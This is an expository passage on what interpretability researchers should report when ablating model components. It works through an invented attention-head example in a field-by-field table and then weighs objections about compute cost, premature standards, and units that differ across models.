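Suppose a researcher studies head 10.4 in an invented model with 16 layers of 16 heads. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model should continue with "are", not "is". The readout is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The last column gives the conclusion a reader could still draw if the report omitted that field.

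| Field | Entry | Conclusion without this field |
|---|---|---|
| Site and hook | Output of head 10.4 before the layer mixes its heads; last token only | "A change somewhere in layer 10's attention lowers the lead" |
| Replacement and reference data | Mean over 1,000 other prompts, half singular and half plural | "Some change to head 10.4 lowers the lead" |
| Size | Median distance 6, in a stream of length 150; average dose 0 | "The lead falls by 0.9, which can't be compared with other heads' effects" |
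| Strengths and signs | Lead of 3.8, 3.0, 2.1, 1.2 and 0.4 at doses +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 | "The lead falls at the one strength tested" |
| Later components | Recomputed; the drop is 1.5 if they keep their original outputs | "The lead falls by 0.9, with or without self-repair" |
| Metric and baseline | Lead of 3.0 before ablation; accuracy falls from 97% to 95% | "Performance falls by an unknown proportion" |
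| Matched controls | 20 shuffled changes lower the lead by 0.2 on average (range −0.1 to 0.4) | "The lead falls, perhaps only because the site is fragile" |
| Joint interventions | Ablating head 11.2 lowers the lead by 0.3; ablating both lowers it by 2.0 | "The model can manage without head 10.4, for unknown reasons" |
| Unnatural states | Keeping later neurons within their natural ranges changes the drop by less than 0.1 | "The lead falls, perhaps through a pathway the model doesn't normally use" |
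| Selection and test data | Chosen from 256 heads on 200 prompts; results from 400 others with different nouns | "The lead falls on prompts that may have been used to choose the head" |
| Claim | The head influences agreement; no claim of necessity | "Head 10.4 matters for agreement", which some readers will take to mean that it is necessary |

A report that includes every field can state a more specific conclusion: "On new agreement prompts, replacing head 10.4's output at the last token with a balanced mean lowers the correct verb's lead from 3.0 to 2.1 logits, while perturbations of the same size lower it by 0.2 on average. The model usually still chooses the correct verb, partly because head 11.2 has a larger effect when head 10.4's output is replaced."

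Leaving out several fields can reverse a report's message. A paper that reported only accuracy, and only for head 10.4, could say that "ablating head 10.4 has almost no effect on agreement". Another paper on the same experiment that reported only the drop with later components held fixed could say that the head supplies half of the lead. Both statements would accurately describe part of the data.

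### Objections

The most practical objection is the amount of computation required. The invented study needs about 30 runs per prompt, or 12,000 in all, and two-thirds of them are for the shuffled controls. That is manageable for a small model. Huang's whole experiment on GPT-2 small, including two versions of every single-head ablation, took under 200 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor. Computation is a real constraint in larger models, and Mueller and colleagues found it impractical to patch every connection exactly. Researchers could scan all the components with a quick method and complete the full set of fields only for the components named in their conclusions. Better records can also save computation. Reblitz-Richardson calculated from saved results that no feasible number of extra prompts would settle one comparison, and cancelled the run.

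Lan and colleagues favour introducing minimal guidelines now, which researchers can revise, because the literature will be harder to organise later. They cite MIAME, a 2001 biology standard that set out the minimum information to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Others worry that it is too early for standards. That objection has more force against standards that prescribe a method, since researchers still disagree about the best default ablation, and the benchmark shows how fixing one puts the others at a disadvantage. Requiring papers to name the replacement value does not favour any ablation method. Lin and Liu recognise that such a requirement could still become a formality, and they suggest that reviewers look for assumptions backed by real tests.

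In exploratory work, researchers can't register a specification for an effect they haven't yet noticed. They can still record what they did and limit the claim, as Kadu and colleagues did by calling their four-point result exploratory. Asiaee's checklist allows researchers to scan many components without a statistical correction if they say that the resulting intervals are optimistic. Researchers could also mark fields such as joint interventions "not tested", so that readers know the small effect of one head might reflect redundancy.

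No natural unit works across models, and this problem is harder to solve. Even the spread of activations reflects different things in different models. In Reblitz-Richardson's measurements, the largest share of the residual stream's variance in a single dimension was 59% in Qwen2.5-7B, 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3. A step equal to the typical spread in Qwen therefore mostly reflects one dimension. Doses avoid this problem but need matched prompts, and a dose of −1 can be a large movement in one model and a tiny one in another.

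It is safer to publish each effect and the distance moved separately, along with the stream's length and the dose where one exists. Readers can then convert between units and compare the shapes of two curves, even when no single number is comparable across the two models. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* instead recommends dividing each effect by the distance moved. This is fair when the response is a straight line, but many of the measured curves bend, so a component's score would change with the strength.
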